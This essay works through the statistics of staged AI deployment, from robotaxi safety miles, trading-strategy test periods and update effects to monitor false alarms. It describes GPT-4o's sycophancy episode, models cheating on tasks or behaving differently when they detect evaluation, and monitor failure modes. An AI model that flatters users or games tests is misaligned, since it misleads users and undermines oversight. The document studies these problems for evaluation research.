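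A successful small trial puts only a loose limit on the harm that a larger release could do. If events happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). That chance is 5% when rm = ln 20, or about 3. With no events in m miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

3/m

The same rule applies to rides or conversations. If nobody is injured in a pilot of 100,000 rides, the injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, expanding to a million rides would lead to about 30 injuries.

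### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in the first half of 2026. A driverless service would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A service with half the national rate would have only a 22% chance of doing so. After a single death, the upper limit on the service's death rate over m miles rises from 3/m to 4.7/m, and the service would need 465 million miles in total.

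By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published safety summary counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 3 crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on the rate is 7.75/m, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence that the service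 has fewer serious crashes. It doesn't show whether the service has fewer deaths, because the limit, equal to 2.9 per 100 million miles, is nearly three times the national death rate.

Waymo had no such crashes in three of its five cities, so the 3/m rule applies to each of them.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
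| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a reduction of 100% for all three, but the result for Atlanta could easily be due to chance. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Austin's limit is only slightly below the benchmark.

Waymo's count may miss some serious crashes, because the company marks a crash's severity as unknown if it cannobtain a police report in time. The human benchmark for serious injuries is not adjusted for unreported crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between 3 and 58. The larger limitation is that the benchmark excludes freeways and, according to Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record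 is therefore weak evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

### How many years prove that a strategy works?

A trading policy produces a result every day, but the results are noisy. Over y years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, which a worthless strategy passes one time in 20, the measured ratio S must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The number of years required is therefore

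y = (1.645/S)²

A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes about 11 years and a ratio of 1 takes about 2.7.

Even these figures are optimistic for a fund planning a trial. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of passing after 11 years, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. For an 80% chance, the fund would need to replace 1.645 in the formula with 2.49.

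| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Gencay similarly concludes that certifying a moderate advantage takes decades of unseen data, unless the strategy makes many separate bets. Four unrelated strategies with equal volatility and Sharpe ratios of 0.5 have a combined ratio of 1, which reduces the data needed from 11 years to 2.7. But strategies that seem unrelated in a calm market may all lose money in the same crisis.

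Strategies that make small gains and occasional large losses take longer to test. The formula for the deflated Sharpe ratio can test a single strategy if its threshold is set to zero. For monthly returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 15, the formula gives a test period of about 15 years instead of 11. A fund that sells options may not know that its returns are so skewed until its first large loss.

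### When the policy or the world changes

These calculations assume that the same policy keeps acting in the same environment. If the developer updates the policy, the old version's record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

According to Quartz, Waymo's safety data covered just over 220 million miles by March 2026, so the company added about 50 million in the next three months. Suppose a company of that size released a new driving policy every three months. If nobody died in that time, the upper limit on the current version's death rate, based on its own miles alone, would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about six times the national rate.

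Combining data from all versions gives a tighter limit on the crash rate, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a service drives 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million, and an update then raises the rate to the human benchmark of 0.21. After another 20 million miles, the service would be expected to have had about 6.7 serious crashes in total. The combined rate would still be 88% below the benchmark, even though the updated policy was no safer than an average driver.

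The developer can reuse some of the evidence about the old version by running both versions on the same recorded situations. If the two choose the same action in 99% of cases, the developer can concentrate testing on the rest. However, the few situations in which they differ may include most of the dangerous ones. The new version's actions also affect which situations it meets later, and the recordings may not include those.

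The standard of comparison can also change. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the national rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. Showing a rate lower than the 2024 figure would take 252 million miles without a death, while the 2025 figure would require 273 million. Part of the further drop to 1.02 in 2026 may be seasonal, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than for the full year.

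A fund that changes strategy once a year never has more than one year of evidence for its current strategy, and the standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1. If the fund replaces strategies only after bad years, luck will also inflate the records of the strategies it keeps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A system can pass every stage of a staged release and still fail if all the stages measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

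OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

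Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions.

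The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of rating. They also measured preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured that approval more precisely, but it would not have fixed this problem.

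OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the problem but might not have revealed it earlier, because the A/B tests had already been a small release and had missed it.

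After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to have volunteers try the model earlier and give direct feedback.

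Four days after it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI published an explanation of the sycophancy that it called an early assessment. The post reports no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward signal, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, from the effects of the other changes. Training the same update without that signal would show how much of the sycophancy it caused.

### Monitors and false alarms

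After release, a developer can run monitors that flag possible problems. One type checks whether live inputs differ from those in training. Such differences matter for reward models as well as policies. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that reward models can become less accurate when questions come from a new field or are harder, or when the reasoning has a different format.

Suppose a monitor scores how unfamiliar each situation is, and the developer sets the threshold so that only one training situation in a thousand exceeds it. A car that checks once a second will then raise about 3.6 alarms an hour even if nothing has changed, and a fleet of 1,000 cars will raise about 3,600. Nobody can investigate them all, but if cars in one city suddenly raise ten times as many alarms as usual, something there has probably changed.

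Even an alarm that rarely goes off can be false. Suppose a fund trains its policy on prices from 2010 to 2024 and sets an alarm to go off whenever volatility exceeds its highest value in those 15 years. If the market has not changed and each of the 16 years from 2010 to 2025 is equally likely to contain the highest value, the alarm still has a 1 in 16 chance of going off in 2025.

Input monitors also miss changes that don't affect the inputs. If a wet road produces the same sensor readings as a dry one, the monitor will not react. Comparing the car's predicted stopping distance with the actual one could reveal the difference, though only after the car has braked.

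Another type of monitor flags outputs that have a high proxy score but no independent support. The independent evidence might be a second judge's rating, a passenger's complaint or a strategy's realised profit. Selection on noise produces large gaps between the proxy score and the independent one even when no policy is exploiting the reward model, so a monitor that relies on the size of the gap alone can raise false alarms.

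In the earlier example, true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average true reward of 1.5. Suppose the independent judge measures true reward exactly, and that among a million answers with that score, 1,000 exploit the reward model and have a true reward of −1.

| Rule for an alarm | Exploits found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
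|---|---|---|---|
| True reward more than 2 points below the proxy score | 1,000 | about 240,000 | 0.4% |
| True reward more than 2.1 points below its expected value of 1.5 | 1,000 | about 1,500 | 40% |

Allowing for the expected gap removes nearly all the false alarms, but most of the remaining alarms are false because exploits are so rare. A real judge also makes mistakes, which would add more false alarms. If the developer makes the rule stricter to reduce the workload, the rule will begin to miss exploits.

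### Policies that can tell tests from use

All of this evidence is less useful if a policy behaves differently when someone is testing it. A policy can do this without understanding that it is being tested. For example, if only simulated images are free of dirt and glare, a driving policy could learn to drive more cautiously whenever the image is clean, and its simulated results would make it look safer than it is.

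A language model can also reason explicitly about whether it is being tested, and a reward-seeking model would have a motive to behave better if it thought it was. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

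A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test. An aware model can still give valid test results if it is invariant. In Anthropic's audit, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company did not report how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

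The effect on test results could be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it believes it is in a test, and it believes this in 96% of test runs. Violations will then appear in only 0.2% of test runs. If 1,000 runs contain no violations, the 3/m rule appears to put an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. But only about 40 of those runs are evidence about real use, so the limit should be 3/40, or 7.5%.

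Researchers can measure the effect by changing only what the model is told about a task's purpose. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that tempted models to cheat and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single task.

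Models can also do worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

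The two studies may be consistent, because peralice's added line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. If so, counting how often a model's output mentions a test is a poor way to correct the test's results, because researchers also need to know what the model infers the test is measuring.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated in a test could make the same mistake after deployment.

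The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should continue to test models before release but rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring. But a model might recognise a small pilot, for instance if its instructions mention one. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary conversations after they end avoids this problem, because the model cannot tell while answering which conversations will be reviewed. If reviewers read 3,000 such conversations and find no failures, the failure rate in use is probably below one in 1,000, provided that the reviewers would recognise a failure.
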